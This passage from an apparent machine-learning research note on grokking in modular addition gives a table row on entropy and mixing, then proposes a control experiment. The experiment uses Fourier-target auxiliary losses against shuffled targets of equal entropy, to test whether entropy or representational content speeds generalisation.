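| Mixing still delays grokking, and entropy reaches the same value just before grokking in every run | Entropy may be a step towards generalisation, or may simply fall along with the circuit |

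The last result would call for a second experiment that changes what the activations encode without changing their entropy. An extra training loss could push ten directions of the final activations towards cosines and sines of the answer at five frequencies. A comparison group would get the same loss, but with the answers randomly reordered around the circle. If all answers are equally common in the training set, both groups' targets have the same covariance, and therefore the same entropy, but only the first group's targets have the structure that addition needs. If both groups grok equally early, low entropy helps by itself. If only the first group speeds up, the content of the representation matters, and entropy is at best an indirect measure of it.
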